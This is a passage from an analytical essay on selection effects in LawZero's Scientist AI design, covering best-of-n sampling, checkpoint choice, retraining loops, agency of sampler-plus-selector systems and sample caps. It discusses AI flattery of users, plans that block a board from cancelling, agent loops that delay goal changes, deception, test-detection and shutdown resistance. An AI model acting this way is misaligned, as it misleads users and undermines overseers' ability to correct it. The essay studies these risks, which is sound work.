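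The experiments with reward models support the inference only indirectly. Gao and colleagues trained their proxies to reproduce judgments of which of two answers was better, which is very different from approximating a posterior, and LawZero has no finished Predictor on which to repeat the experiment. Once it has one, a simple test would be to collect forecasting questions whose answers are already known, sort them at random into groups of ten, a hundred and a thousand, and keep only the forecast with the highest probability in each group. If the selected forecasts of 97% come true 97% of the time at every group size, choosing the highest probability does not favor mistakes.

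### How much Bayesian averaging protects

The best reply to this argument is that an exact posterior would pass the test. Aouad and colleagues prove the general result as a step toward their main theorem. If each candidate's score is its average true value under the posterior, and the selector has no other information about those values, then the winner's true value equals its score on average. The optimizer's curse therefore does not occur, however many candidates the selector compares.

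This is because a posterior average already accounts for how unreliable the evidence is. The business owner could get the same protection by multiplying each plan's apparent advantage by the fraction that is real for plans of its type, which is 94% for familiar plans and 31% for unusual ones. An unusual plan that looks $200,000 better than average would then count as only $62,000 better. A familiar plan would nearly always rank first, and her real gain would be $118,000 instead of $67,000.

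Averaging over theories helps in a similar way. If ten theories are equally probable, and a plan would certainly succeed under one but has a 10% chance under each of the others, its average score is only 19%. To reach the top of the Predictor's ranking by mistake, a plan has to look good under most of the plausible theories, and such plans should be far rarer than those that exploit a flaw in just one. This is an advantage over the reward models in the experiments, each of which gave a single score with no measure of doubt.

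The protection is only as good as the posterior, however. The theories all come from the same data and prior, and if they all leave out the same danger, averaging won't reveal it. Bengio and colleagues say that their theorems do not establish whether the data contain enough information for the posterior to recognize the relevant hazards. The score also equals the true value only on average across all the worlds the prior allows, weighted by their probability. This equality is not guaranteed to hold in the actual world if the prior was badly wrong about it.

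The Predictor will also only approximate the posterior, and averaging over a small set of the Explainer's samples adds noise. Suppose a thousand plans each have a 40% chance of success, and the system estimates each chance from 100 sampled explanations, each predicting either success or failure. Chance alone makes the estimates vary by about 5 percentage points, and the highest of the thousand will be about 56%. Estimating the winning plan's chance again from new samples would bring it back to about 40%, but probably wouldn't correct a mistake in how the Predictor judges the explanations.

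For safety-critical uses, Bengio and colleagues recommend conservative margins, and no answer when uncertainty is large. But a margin that is large enough for a single estimate can be too small for the highest of many. If the errors are normally distributed, a margin of two standard deviations covers about 98% of single estimates, but the highest estimate among a thousand equally good plans is usually more than three standard deviations too high. The margin therefore has to grow with the number of candidates, but that number isn't available to the Predictor when it receives each query separately.

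None of these protections applies if the selector ranks the samples by her own score. For example, the business owner might take a thousand plans from the sampler and rank them with her spreadsheet. The posterior then affects only which plans she sees, and errors in her spreadsheet help determine which one she carries out.

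## Selection by many users, by developers and through training data

When many people draw samples, possibly nobody knows how strong the overall selection was, unlike the business owner, who knows she drew a thousand plans. Suppose that after an air crash, 1,000 people each ask a Scientist AI for ten theories of the cause, and the most striking theory reaches the news. Picking the best from each person's samples and then the best of those gives the same result as picking the best of all the samples at once, so readers see the most striking of 10,000 theories, although nobody drew more than ten.

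Suppose the evidence gives sabotage a posterior probability of 0.05%, and everyone finds it the most striking theory. A user who draws ten samples has a 0.5% chance of getting it, but among 1,000 such users there is a 99.3% chance that at least one will. News outlets will then report, truthfully, that the AI proposed sabotage. They would almost certainly have reported the same thing if sabotage had been ten times as probable, so readers learn very little about the crash from the report. Limiting each user to ten samples would not have prevented this.

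The effect depends on users agreeing about which theories are striking. If they shared theories at random, there would be no selection, and if their tastes differ, selection is weaker than choosing the best of 10,000 samples by a single standard.

### Selective publication in science

Scientists have a similar problem with multiple testing. If a drug is useless, and each trial has a 2.5% chance of showing a significant benefit by luck, then 20 trials have a 40% chance of at least one success. Scientists usually correct for this by demanding stronger evidence when there are more tests, but that works only if someone knows how many tests there were.

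Companies must report all their mid- and late-stage trials of a drug to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to get it approved, so researchers can compare the agency's files with the published results. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) makes this comparison for 30 trials of four antidepressants approved between 2008 and 2013. The FDA judged 15 of the trials positive, and journals published all 15 with the same conclusion. Only 7 of the 15 negative trials were published as negative, and the rest were either unpublished or presented as successes. For vilazodone, journals published the two positive trials but none of the five negative ones.

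For the newer antidepressants, the average benefit over placebo was 0.24 standard deviations in the FDA's data and 0.29 in the journals, about a fifth higher. Selection had been worse for 12 older drugs. *Effectiveness of antidepressants* reports that the FDA judged 38 of the 74 trials of these drugs positive, and that all but one of the 38 appeared in journals. Turner and colleagues found that only 11% of the negative trials had a journal article that agreed with the FDA, and that the journals overstated the benefit by 0.10 standard deviations, compared with 0.05 for the newer drugs. Between the two periods, new rules required companies to register trials and report their results. But the newer trials were also about three times as large, which makes lucky results less likely, so the rules may not explain all of the improvement.

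This selection was weak, but it still raised the apparent benefit by a fifth. When half the trials are positive, hiding the other half at most doubles each positive result's share of the visible trials. Choosing the best of 10,000 samples can multiply an output's share by 10,000.

### Developers who choose among models

During training, developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, and later choose one to release. Choosing by how well each checkpoint does after release can favor models whose answers change the world to match those answers.

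Suppose a developer tests two checkpoints by asking which small banks will fail this year, and publishes their forecasts for two similar groups of banks. Checkpoint A gives each bank in its group a 10% chance of failing, and 10% fail. Checkpoint B gives each bank in its group a 95% chance, customers rush to withdraw their money, and 95% fail. A standard penalty for forecasts is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened. This penalty averages 0.33 for A and 0.20 for B, so the developer keeps B. B's penalty is lower because its forecasts led banks to fail, so the developer has selected it for causing failures even though nobody trained it to do so.

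*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) studied this kind of effect in simulated news recommendation, where an algorithm can improve its results by changing who uses it. Changing the training method can expose a previously hidden incentive to do this. Population-based training, which trains many models at once and replaces the weaker ones with altered copies of the stronger ones, could lead to high levels of failure.

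OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. The update's training had included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, so OpenAI launched it. The company began withdrawing the update three days after the release was complete. Both the reward and the launch decision favored a model that pleased people, and this case doesn't show how much each contributed.

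When a developer chooses a model rather than a single answer, that choice affects how the system will respond to millions of later questions. If one checkpoint in twenty tends to flatter users, a developer who picks a checkpoint at random has a 5% chance of getting a flatterer. If flatterers are also always the most popular, a developer who tries twenty independently trained checkpoints and keeps the most popular has a 64% chance of getting one.

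Rare traits are much harder to select for. Keeping the best of a hundred models can make a given kind of model at most a hundred times as likely. If dangerous Predictors are as rare as in LawZero's mental-health illustration, that increase hardly matters. It matters more if the developer trains new models from each winner and selects again, because the increases can multiply from round to round.

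### LawZero's rule for training

LawZero's answer is consequence-invariant training. Under Requirement 3.36 in the July paper by Bengio and colleagues, the training objective, the rule for updating the model and the rule for choosing checkpoints may not reward, penalize, rank or select a Predictor because of the real, predicted or desired consequences of deploying its answers. The developer may choose among checkpoints only by measures calculated from the fixed training dataset.

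The rule would catch checkpoint B. On past records, where its forecasts had no influence and 10% of banks failed, B's average penalty would be 2.70, compared with 0.33 for A. The rule would also have excluded the thumbs-up reward and the popularity test in OpenAI's case. A Predictor may still learn to forecast the consequences of actions, including the release of its own answer. Its training loss then depends on whether the forecast matches the posterior, not on whether anyone likes the outcome.

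Bengio and colleagues exclude even a preference for avoiding harm. A company should withdraw a Predictor that is hurting people, but if it keeps replacing Predictors until nobody notices any harm, it also selects for harm that nobody notices. Suppose 90% of Predictors are safe, 9% cause visible harm and 1% cause hidden harm. Discarding the visibly harmful ones raises the share with hidden harm only from 1% to 1.1%. If instead 5% were safe, 90% caused visible harm and 5% caused hidden harm, half of the remaining Predictors would cause hidden harm. Withdrawing a bad model is therefore sensible when failures are rare but much less reassuring when most models fail.

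The rule also binds only the developer who adopts it. If customers choose the company whose Predictor flatters them, the market selects for consequences even if every company trained its own model correctly.

### The shuffling test

Requirement 3.36 deals with explicit signals. Requirement 5.4 is a mathematical condition meant to exclude preferences about the future more generally. It uses shuffles, which swap possible futures for others that share the same past and have the same probability under the prior. For a fair coin tossed tomorrow, a shuffle could swap heads and tails, both in the outcomes and in every question about them.

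An objective passes the test if it gives a Predictor the same loss as its shuffled version. If a developer adds a bonus whenever the Predictor's published answers lead to heads, the objective fails, because the shuffled version leads to tails and gets no bonus. The probability that a training step moves from one Predictor to another must also stay the same when both are shuffled. Bengio and colleagues prove that the exact posterior is unaffected by any such shuffle. They don't require every Predictor during training to be unaffected, because a partly trained one will make asymmetric mistakes.

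The paper's Example 5.6 shows what the condition can prevent. A number moves up or down by one at each step. The chance that it moves up equals the Predictor's published forecast, but always stays between 25% and 75%. Any forecast within those limits makes itself true, so accuracy alone doesn't determine which one to publish. A Predictor could therefore steer the number toward 10 by forecasting a 75% chance of an upward move whenever the number was below 10 and 25% whenever it was above. Every forecast would be perfectly accurate, and the number would drift toward 10 and stay near it.

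The shuffle here is a mirror that exchanges up with down and each number with its negative. A Predictor that the mirror leaves unchanged must satisfy

forecast of "up" at position z = 1 − forecast of "up" at position −z

The forecast must therefore be 50% at zero, and if it is 75% at 5, it must be 25% at −5. The Predictor can't push the number toward 10 from both 5 and −5, because any push toward 10 from one value comes with an equal push toward −10 from its negative.

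A Predictor that steers a number toward zero passes the test, because zero is its own mirror image. One that always pushes the number further from zero also passes, by the same equation. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge the first gap and add that the strength of the protection depends on how many suitable symmetries exist, which they have not analyzed. Outcomes that people care about are seldom so symmetric. A bank's failure and its survival, for example, are rarely equally probable, so simply swapping them is not a valid shuffle. Bengio and colleagues argue that rearranging the random noise behind events supplies many subtler shuffles, but say that the condition is hard to check from a system's behavior.

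### Winners as training data

Selected outputs can also affect later models by becoming training data. The image generator Midjourney offers four pictures for each request, and users ask for a larger version of the one they like. The public dataset JourneyDB contains only pictures that users enlarged, so a model trained on it learns from pictures that users selected.

Suppose users always pick the best of four pictures by the same standard, and each new model exactly reproduces the distribution of the pictures they picked. One draw from the second model is then equivalent to the best of four draws from the first. The best of four draws from the second model is equivalent to the best of 16 from the first, and after five rounds of retraining, a single draw is equivalent to the best of 1,024. A user who accepts the first picture she gets then receives a heavily optimized one, even though no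 user has compared more than four at a time.

In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) studied a softer version. People see K samples and pick one with probability proportional to e^r, where r is the sample's reward. The next model trains on the picks. After one round, any output is less than K times as likely as it was in the previous model. For very large K, each round multiplies an output's probability by e^r and rescales, so t rounds multiply it by e^(rt) and rescale. Retraining then has much the same effect as lowering the temperature a little each round.

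Their main theorem covers models that train only on picked samples. The distribution converges to the part of the original distribution with the highest reward, and everything else disappears. Along the way, the average of e^r rises in every round by at least

((K − 1)/K) × (variance of e^r) / (highest e^r)

so improvement stops only when all outputs are equally good by the standard people are using. The proof assumes that each model fits its data perfectly, that people's taste stays the same and that the first model already produces top-scoring outputs with some positive probability. Like a single round of best-of-n, this process can't find something that the original sampler would never produce.

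Ferbach and colleagues tested the idea on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. In each round, their model generated 50,000 images and trained on 2,500 of them, selected using a reward. When the reward was an image classifier's confidence that a picture showed an airplane, the output collapsed toward airplanes within ten rounds. In a second test, the reward was the classifier's confidence in whichever class it rated most likely. This reward did not specify a class, but the classes' shares of the output still became increasingly unequal, presumably because the classifier is more confident about some classes than others.

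### Mixing in original data

Real datasets also contain material that nobody selected from a model's output. When Ferbach and colleagues made two-thirds of the training data real photographs, the classes stayed roughly equal, and the average reward rose for a while before levelling off. Original data can therefore prevent a collapse, but selection still has some effect.

How much remains depends on the mixture. In the table below, 1% of the first model's pictures are sunsets, users choose from four pictures, and they are ten times as likely to pick a given sunset as a given picture of anything else. The figures come from applying this choice rule repeatedly, with sunsets kept at 1% of the unselected data.

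| Rounds of retraining | Sunsets, selected data only | Sunsets, half original data | Sunsets, 80% original data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 2% | 1.4% |
| 3 | 25% | 6% | 1.8% |
| 5 | 88% | 13% | 1.9% |
| Long run | 100% | 36% | 2.0% |

If each selected item is the winner among K choices, and the selected share of the data, c, is less than 1/K, then no output can become more than (1 − c)/(1 − cK) times as likely as it was originally, however many rounds there are. Ferbach and colleagues prove a limit on KL divergence equal to the logarithm of this factor. With 20% selected data and four choices, the factor is 4. But if the selected items are winners out of a thousand, the guarantee disappears once they make up 0.1% of the data. A small amount of heavily selected material may therefore matter more than a large amount of lightly selected material.

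Malicious selection is harder to counteract by adding real data. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment with attackers who manipulated which samples were picked, and found that a limited amount of real data was not a sufficient defense.

Some developers deliberately train selection into the model, which they call best-of-n distillation. *BOND* (2024) trains a language model to match the best-of-n distribution, so that one sample can replace the best of many. *Faster WIND* (2024) explains that the starting model can also be updated during this process, which makes the process a loop. Training only on the best samples may work less well. When Gui and colleagues tried it on language models, they saw only a marginal improvement, and they got better results by also using the worst samples. An accidental loop might therefore progress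 more slowly than the theorem suggests, although the airplane experiment needed only ten rounds.

### What labels do to selected data

LawZero's rule keeps feedback out of a training run, but an earlier Predictor's answers can still influence the training data for a later version. Bengio and colleagues' formal model excludes any causal path from a Predictor's answers to its own training data. However, they allow later observations, including the effects of those answers, to enter a future dataset as contextualized records.

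The labels protect well against false or doubtful claims. Fornasiere and colleagues imagine an internet flooded with text saying that the Earth is flat. An ordinary language model would learn to repeat the claim, whereas a contextualized one would mainly learn about the people who write it. The same should hold for the sabotage theory. The old Predictor based its 0.05% probability on evidence that the new one also has. A thousand posts that merely repeat the theory add no evidence, so an accurate new Predictor would still give it 0.05%.

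The Explainer might still propose the theory more often. When a query involves someone's claim, the July design requires the Explainer to include the statement that the claim is true among those it proposes. If a thousand posts about sabotage enter the training data, the Explainer may learn to propose sabotage as an explanation more readily, even though the Predictor gives it no more weight.

Labels also can't replace records that nobody made. Suppose 1,000 companies follow a plan from the Scientist AI, and it works for 100 of them. Of these, 90 publish their results, but only 90 of the 900 failures do. The new dataset contains 180 accurate records, each with a source and a date, and half describe successes. A Predictor that accounts for the difference in publication rates (90% for successes and 10% for failures) can recover the true success rate of 10%. One that treats publication as random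 will estimate 50%. One that gives the two explanations equal weight will estimate 30%.

The July design allows for this correction because Bengio and colleagues include variables for which statements got into the dataset, so the Predictor can reason about why it sees one record and not another. Whether it reasons correctly depends on evidence about the missing records, which for antidepressants came from the FDA. Bengio and colleagues leave deliberately manipulated data out of their analysis and consider it very unlikely that data would push the posterior toward a particular effect by accident. Ferbach's result makes that judgment look somewhat optimistic, since people's ordinary preferences can push data steadily in one direction without anyone intending it, though that direction needn't be harmful.

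The problem is harder when the records are complete and true. In the earlier factory example, 2% of plans included a contract that stopped the board from cancelling, but a company that drew a hundred plans and ranked them by predicted success chose such a plan 87% of the time. If half of all new factories come from this procedure, about 44% of new factories will have the contract. A later Scientist AI that learns from those factories will correctly predict that companies often plan this way. If someone then asks it for a single typical plan, that plan will include the contract about 44% of the time, even though the user hasn't ranked anything. A quantilizer built on these plans would keep its mathematical guarantee, but the guarantee would be relative to a base distribution that selection has already changed.

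Here the label doesn't remove the selection, but it gives developers a way to do so. Because each record carries a date, they could ask for the plan a company would have chosen before the Scientist AI existed, which would bring the share back to about 2%. They would also lose whatever companies had learned about building factories since then. Filtering by source would lose less of this knowledge, but it works only if companies admit which plans came from the AI.

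## Whether a sampler with a selector is an agent

In the examples so far, a sampler with no preferences proposes candidates, and a person or program with a preference picks one. LawZero's safety argument is about the sampler. If the sampler and selector together make an agent, the usual worries about agents apply to the combination, even if everything LawZero claims about the Predictor is true.

### What LawZero claims

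LawZero accepts that people can build agents around its system. Bengio and colleagues distinguish predicting what an agent will do from being an agent. A Predictor can forecast that a fraudster will lie to a bank without aiming to deceive the bank. Their July 2026 guarantees concern goals that arise inside the Predictor, and they write that these guarantees "do not preclude" its use in an agentic system. They leave to future work whether agentic scaffolds are safe and whether the guarantees still hold when several Predictors interact.

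They also answer the objection that a useful AI has to be active to gather information and run experiments. They reply that the part that acts need not be the part that has to stay honest. A scaffold or a team of people can search databases and run simulations, while the Predictor only receives the results. If a learned component chooses which tools to call, its designers should reward it for improving the Predictor's training objective and never for effects on the world. The agency is then in code that auditors can read rather than in unreadable learned weights.

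However, reading the code may not be enough. An auditor who opens the factory company's scaffold will find a line that explicitly ranks plans by predicted success. The contract that stops the board from cancelling does not appear in that line, although plans with it usually win. The July paper gives more cautious examples of acceptable criteria, including accuracy on the training data, fixed test suites and estimates of harm. Bengio and colleagues say these rules are sufficient for their own analysis and leave the rules for more capable agents to later work.

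The Guardrail has a related weakness, because its designers must first define the harm it should prevent. Bengio and colleagues write that a definition that withstands optimization pressure would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. They add that theirs need not be perfect, since it affects only the Guardrail and the safety analysis. That seems reasonable as long as nobody optimizes against the Guardrail, but a company does so, even if unintentionally, when it ranks its plans and carries out the best one the Guardrail allows. Suppose the designers define the harm as "the board loses its legal right to cancel". The Guardrail will block plans that remove the right, but the highest-ranked plan it allows may leave the right in place and make it ruinous to use.

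The Guardrail also treats withholding an answer as the safe choice. But stopping can be dangerous for an agent in the middle of a task, for example when it has shut down a reactor's heating but not yet opened the cooling valves. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that an agent needs a cautious default action instead, which someone would have to design for each use.

### The chess classifier

Some critics think LawZero draws the line between predictors and agents too sharply. The 2025 proposal counts a chess program as goal-directed, but not a plain classifier. Raymond D replied on the forum LessWrong that one could easily train a classifier to rate chess moves by quality. That classifier becomes a player, with no internal change, once somebody treats its outputs as moves. ZME Science's *New chess AI achieves top human performance* describes a practical example, a model that plays at the level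 of top humans without searching ahead for the best move.

Suppose a model accurately predicts that White will win 70% of the time after move A, 50% after move B and 20% after move C. A program playing White could pick the move with the highest figure to try to win, the lowest to try to lose, or the one nearest 50% to give a beginner an even game. The model is the same in all three cases, so the goal must come from the rule for choosing the move.

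This supports LawZero's claim that the predictor itself has no goal. It also supports Raymond D's point that we can't infer much from the label "non-agentic" about what happens when people use the model, because one line of code turns it into a player.

Another commenter on Bengio and colleagues' 2025 summary went further and argued that acting on the system's advice in any way makes it an agent. A reply rejected this and offered a useful test. A powerful agent chooses its outputs to cause an outcome even when people try to prevent it, so its outputs have to change with what people intend to do about them. An oracle, meaning a system that only answers questions, chooses its outputs by a standard such as truth, which doesn't depend on how anyone will react. (The commenter set aside self-fulfilling predictions.)

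A Scientist AI's sampler passes this test, but a selector can fail it. Suppose two factory plans contain the same contract. The board has a 20% chance of approving the plan that describes the contract on the first page, and an 80% chance of approving the one that describes it in an appendix. If either plan has a 60% chance of working once approved, their overall chances of success are 12% and 48%, so ranking by predicted success puts the appendix version first. If the board announced that it would read every appendix, that version would lose its advantage and another plan might rank first. The sampler would still propose the same plans, but the selector's choice depends on how people intend to respond.

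If the company ranked the plans with a spreadsheet that ignored the board, the two versions would score the same. The sampler and selector together are therefore most like an agent when the score accounts for people's reactions, which an accurate Predictor would do well. Better predictions can make the whole system more agentic without making the sampler itself more agentic.

The commenters disagreed less than it first seemed. The one who proposed the test accepted that a scaffold with feedback from the world could produce dangerous agency, but thought training mattered most. Training can range from rewarding a system for a company's share price over many years, which almost guarantees a powerful agent, to rewarding it only for the answers themselves, which makes one much less likely. Raymond D agreed that there was a spectrum and that LawZero's proposals pushed in the right direction, but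 thought people could build an agent by accident whenever an oracle's answers had a consistent effect on the world, even without feedback.

*Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* argues that a system can't learn which events cause which from passive data alone. It also needs either assumptions about causes or the ability to act and see what happens. One reader replied that useful assumptions are easy to find, for example that causes come before effects and that people usually describe causes correctly. Passive data is probably more useful than the post suggests, since the Scientist AI can learn from experiments that people have already run. But questions nobody has tested require a new experiment, and whoever chooses that experiment is acting.

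### The 2012 argument about tool AI

People argued about a similar proposal long before LawZero existed. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Holden Karnofsky (2012), then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticized the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, for neglecting the difference between tools and agents. This was one of several objections, and *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reprinted it for separate discussion. Karnofsky's main example was Google Maps, which plans routes far better than he could but has no utility that it seeks to maximize. He also argued that IBM's quiz program Watson acted as an agent when it spoke its answers on the television show *Jeopardy!*, but could just as well display its top candidates with scores and let a person choose.

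Luke Muehlhauser, who reviewed a draft for the institute, thought the tool objection was mistaken but admitted that the institute had not answered it clearly in writing. By September 2012, according to Karnofsky, Muehlhauser and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute, had both posted responses. *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* cites Yudkowsky's posts on tool AI as showing that it does not solve alignment, and applies the same objection to the Scientist AI.

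Google Maps is an unusually favorable example because minimizing travel time is close to what a driver wants, the candidates are all routes along existing roads, and the driver can see most of what a route involves. A score for a factory plan leaves out more of what people want, there are many more ways to achieve a high score, and some of the plan's effects may not appear for years.

Watson in tool mode is close to a sampler whose user does the selecting. Its safety depends on the user's judgment, which protects her less as the number of candidates grows. She can easily judge three quiz answers. But if the business owner needs 20 minutes to read a plan, reading a thousand would take her more than eight working weeks. She will read only the few with the highest scores, so the scores will determine most of the selection before she reads anything.

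### Adding up the pillars

The combined system has all three pillars of agency in LawZero's account. The sampler supplies intelligence, the selector supplies a goal, and the scaffold supplies affordances. The reason for thinking the Predictor can't be a dangerous agent therefore doesn't apply to the combined system.

A sampler with a selector can still be a weak agent. A person who asks for two plans and chooses the one she prefers adds little goal-directedness, and if she has to carry out the plan herself, the system gains no new affordances. It is more natural to say that she was already an agent and now has better advice. A program that ranks a thousand plans every hour and executes the highest-ranked one is a new agent, because it can run without a person once someone has decided how to score the plans.

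The post *Decomposing agency capabilities without desires* divides agency into goals, planning, the capacity to carry plans out, and awareness of one's situation. It cites management consulting as an existing case in which these parts are separated. A company that hires ten consultancies and adopts the proposal with the highest projected profit is using best-of-10. Unlike the Scientist AI's sampler, the consultants have interests of their own, but the company chooses among their proposals in the same way that a selector chooses among samples.

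A sampler without memory most obviously lacks awareness of its situation, which the scaffold's text file supplies in the earlier delivery example. An inspector who examined the parts separately would find a neutral sampler, a short ranking rule, an email program and a text file, none of which looks dangerous. Developers therefore need to test the assembled system as well as the Predictor.

*Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* praises the division of agency into three pillars (intelligence, goals and the ability to act) but argues that enough intelligence easily leads to the other two. If a well-trained Predictor gains them, it will most likely be because people find its answers useful and give it goals and the ability to act.

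### Choosing a plan and steering toward a goal

Abram Demski's *Selection vs Control* (2019) separates two processes that people often call optimization. A selection process generates many candidates, gets feedback on each and outputs one, and only the final output matters. A control process takes a single path through the world, and every decision along it matters. Demski's example of control is a heat-seeking missile, which can't try several flights and keep the best.

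Best-of-n is selection in Demski's sense, because the business owner can leave 999 plans in a file, where they affect nobody. Demski describes a filter, which accepts some candidates and rejects the rest, as the most basic kind of selection, with limited power because it runs only once. The delivery agent is a controller, because each email it sends changes its later options. When it samples ten possible emails and sends the one with the best prediction, it is a controller that uses selection.

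Chess programs have the same structure, since they consider many moves before playing one, and each move they play affects the game. Demski calls search inside a controller the best known way to build very powerful controllers, and says such a system seems clearly agent-like. But Demski doesn't treat search as necessary for agency. On this view, things start to look agent-like somewhere between a thermostat and a chess program, and plants fall in that range because they achieve complicated results without any obvious search.

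The measure of agency that Bengio proposed in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* depends heavily on the amount of steering. He calls a system agentic if it achieves goals robustly, despite chance events and opponents, and measures the degree by how unlikely a random policy would be to do the same. In his example from Go, one move in a hundred is good and a player needs about a hundred good moves to win. Random play would succeed with a probability of 10^(−200), so a player who wins reliably has about 664 bits of agency.

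Suppose a sampler proposes Go moves at random, and a Predictor can tell which ones are good. A scaffold that draws a thousand moves each turn and plays the best one will find a good move on every turn in 99.6% of games. By Bengio's measure, this achievement takes 664 bits, even though the sampler has no skill. If the same 100,000 draws were used to make a thousand complete sequences of moves, keeping the best sequence would add at most 10 bits. This fits the view of the commenter who proposed the test above, who thought asking an oracle for a plan was much less worrying than connecting it to the world in a loop.

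Selection and control are harder to separate when a plan contains instructions for several situations. A factory plan might specify what to do if the board objects, a supplier fails or a newspaper asks questions. Someone who follows it can respond to these problems without consulting the system again, so a single round of selection can produce a plan that works as a controller. Demski also doubts that the distinction is exact. Evolution selects among organisms, for example, but every candidate organism affects the real world.

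### Compared with a trained agent

The table compares the main risks of a sampler used in two ways with those of an agent trained by reinforcement learning, assuming that LawZero has trained the Predictor successfully.

| Risk | One plan chosen from many | Loop that chooses and acts | Trained agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The stated goal omits something important | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Harmful means of reaching the goal | Yes, if the sampler proposes them | Yes, including rarer ones | Yes |
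| Deliberate misuse | Yes | Yes | Yes, though the model may refuse |
| Resistance to a change of goal | Only through steps in the plan | Through the actions chosen | Also through the model's own aims |
| A hidden goal in the model | No | No | Possible |
| Deliberate deception by the model | No | No | Possible |

The first two risks also apply to a sampler with a selector because they depend on what a plan contains. If a trained agent and a ranking program choose from the same thousand plans by the same score, they will choose the same plan, and its contract will bind the board just as tightly either way.

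Misuse may even be easier with a sampler. Bengio and colleagues place the Guardrail in the scaffold, so someone with direct access to the Predictor can write their own scaffold and leave the Guardrail out. In their 2025 summary, they mention military and economic misuse of this kind, and they do not claim that the Predictor's lack of goals would prevent it.

The biggest advantage of a sampler with a selector over a trained agent is that its goal is written down. An engineer can replace profit with safety in the ranking rule and apply it to the same thousand plans within minutes. Nothing in the sampler works against the change, since it would generate the same plans in the same proportions under either rule. By contrast, Bengio and colleagues cite growing evidence of deception and self-preservation in current AI systems, including systems that change their behavior when they detect a test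 and systems that resist being shut down. The researchers suspect that such goals come from imitating people and from training that rewards a model for the effects of its outputs.

This advantage is smaller when the selector is a person. The plant manager who kept the theory that suited her never wrote down a rule and may not know what rule she followed. A written goal also becomes harder to change once someone acts on it. If an agent loop ranks actions by their chance of cutting delivery costs, and an engineer is likely to change that goal next month, an action that delays her will rank higher. The selected action may therefore protect the goal even though nothing in the sampler favors keeping it.

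Selecting among plans doesn't by itself create a hidden goal in the model, because the Predictor's weights stay the same however many plans the user draws. But selection can produce a system with hidden goals when the candidates are themselves AI systems. A commenter on the 2025 summary imagined randomly sampling neural network weights until one network performed well, and doubted that anyone would consider this safer than ordinary training. If a user samples programs for running a company and keeps the one that earns the most in a simulation, she is in effect training an agent. The winning program may pursue aims that nobody specified but that happened to earn money in the simulation. The same can happen when a winning plan includes building an AI agent.

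Deception can be unintended or deliberate. The factory plan with the contract in an appendix could mislead the board, although neither the sampler nor the ranking program intended to. The company can check for this by asking the Predictor whether the plan contains a step that would make the project hard to cancel. If LawZero's training has worked, the Predictor has no reason to protect the plan, so its answer should be honest, though it may be mistaken. A deceptive trained agent might lie about its own plan, and further questions would not reliably reveal the lie.

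## Limiting what users can draw and ask

LawZero can limit how many answers a user gets, what form they take and which questions the system accepts, but it can't control what she does with a thousand plans on her own computer.

### A cap on samples

If a provider lets each user draw at most k answers to a question, choosing among them can't make any answer more than k times as likely as it would be in a single draw, whatever score the user applies. The provider can enforce this limit by counting draws, without defining harm. But k is hard to choose, because harmless uses need many draws too. The table applies four caps to examples from earlier sections.

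| Cap | Top-ranked factory plan stops the board from cancelling | A theory with 1% probability appears | Typical error when averaging theories (true risk 40%) | Valid proof found, if one attempt in 1,000 is valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 1% | 49 points | 0.1% |
| 10 | 18% | 10% | 15 points | 1% |
| 100 | 87% | 63% | 5 points | 10% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 1.5 points | 63% |

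A cap of ten samples keeps the contract out of most winning factory plans. But it also gives a scientist little chance of seeing an unlikely theory, and it makes the averages she takes over her samples too rough for most decisions. The mathematician loses most, even though her selection does no harm, so a provider might exempt questions whose answers a program can check.

In some problems, users could be limited to very few samples and lose almost nothing. Gwern's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* cites a result from queueing theory. If everyone joins the shorter of two randomly chosen queues, the longest waits become far shorter than if everyone joins one at random, and a third or fourth option adds little. Users would lose more from a limit of two when ranking plans. If scores are normally distributed, the better of two plans is on average only 0.56 standard deviations above the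 mean, little more than a third of the gain from ten draws, so users have good reason to want more than two.

The provider also has to decide what counts as one question. A user who builds a plan in ten steps and draws ten options at each step stays within a cap of ten draws per question, but she can make a plan ten billion times as likely. To prevent this, the provider would have to multiply together the number of draws at each step and limit the total for the whole project. With a limit of 100, she could take the best of a hundred plans once, the best of ten at two steps, or the best of two at six steps.

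Caps also fail when people pool their samples, as with the 1,000 users who each drew ten theories of the air crash. One person with a hundred accounts can do the same on purpose. To prevent this, the provider would have to verify identities and compare queries across customers, which many companies would dislike for confidentiality reasons. It is unclear whether any AI provider now limits repeated sampling for safety reasons. Ordinary limits on requests per minute wouldn't be enough, because someone can spread a thousand requests over a day and still keep the best answer.

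### The same answer to the same query

The 2025 design by Bengio and colleagues keeps no memory between queries and always gives the same answer to the same query, so a user cannot collect different samples by repeating a request.

The developer could make the system give the same answer whenever a query is repeated. This is natural for probabilities, because each query has one correct value. A sampler draws at random, so the developer would have to fix its random numbers for each query, for example by calculating them from the query's text. A program could then get a new draw by changing a word. The developer could convert every query to a standard wording first, but users could still add an irrelevant detail, such as the color of a factory's doors. The rule would mostly stop people who repeat a query because they didn't like the first answer.

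Rewording a question can also shift the probabilities. If changes of wording move an estimate by about 2 percentage points, the most favorable of a hundred wordings will give an estimate about 5 points too high. The plant manager could then raise the stable theory's probability from 8.6% to nearly 14%, which is much less harmful than hiding the number altogether.

Repeatable answers have a less obvious drawback when the system returns a single theory. If the system happens to draw the stable theory for the reactor question, every engineer who asks in those words will get that theory. They may mistake it for the system's overall conclusion, and none of them will learn that the runaway theory has a probability of 40%.

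### Probabilities without samples

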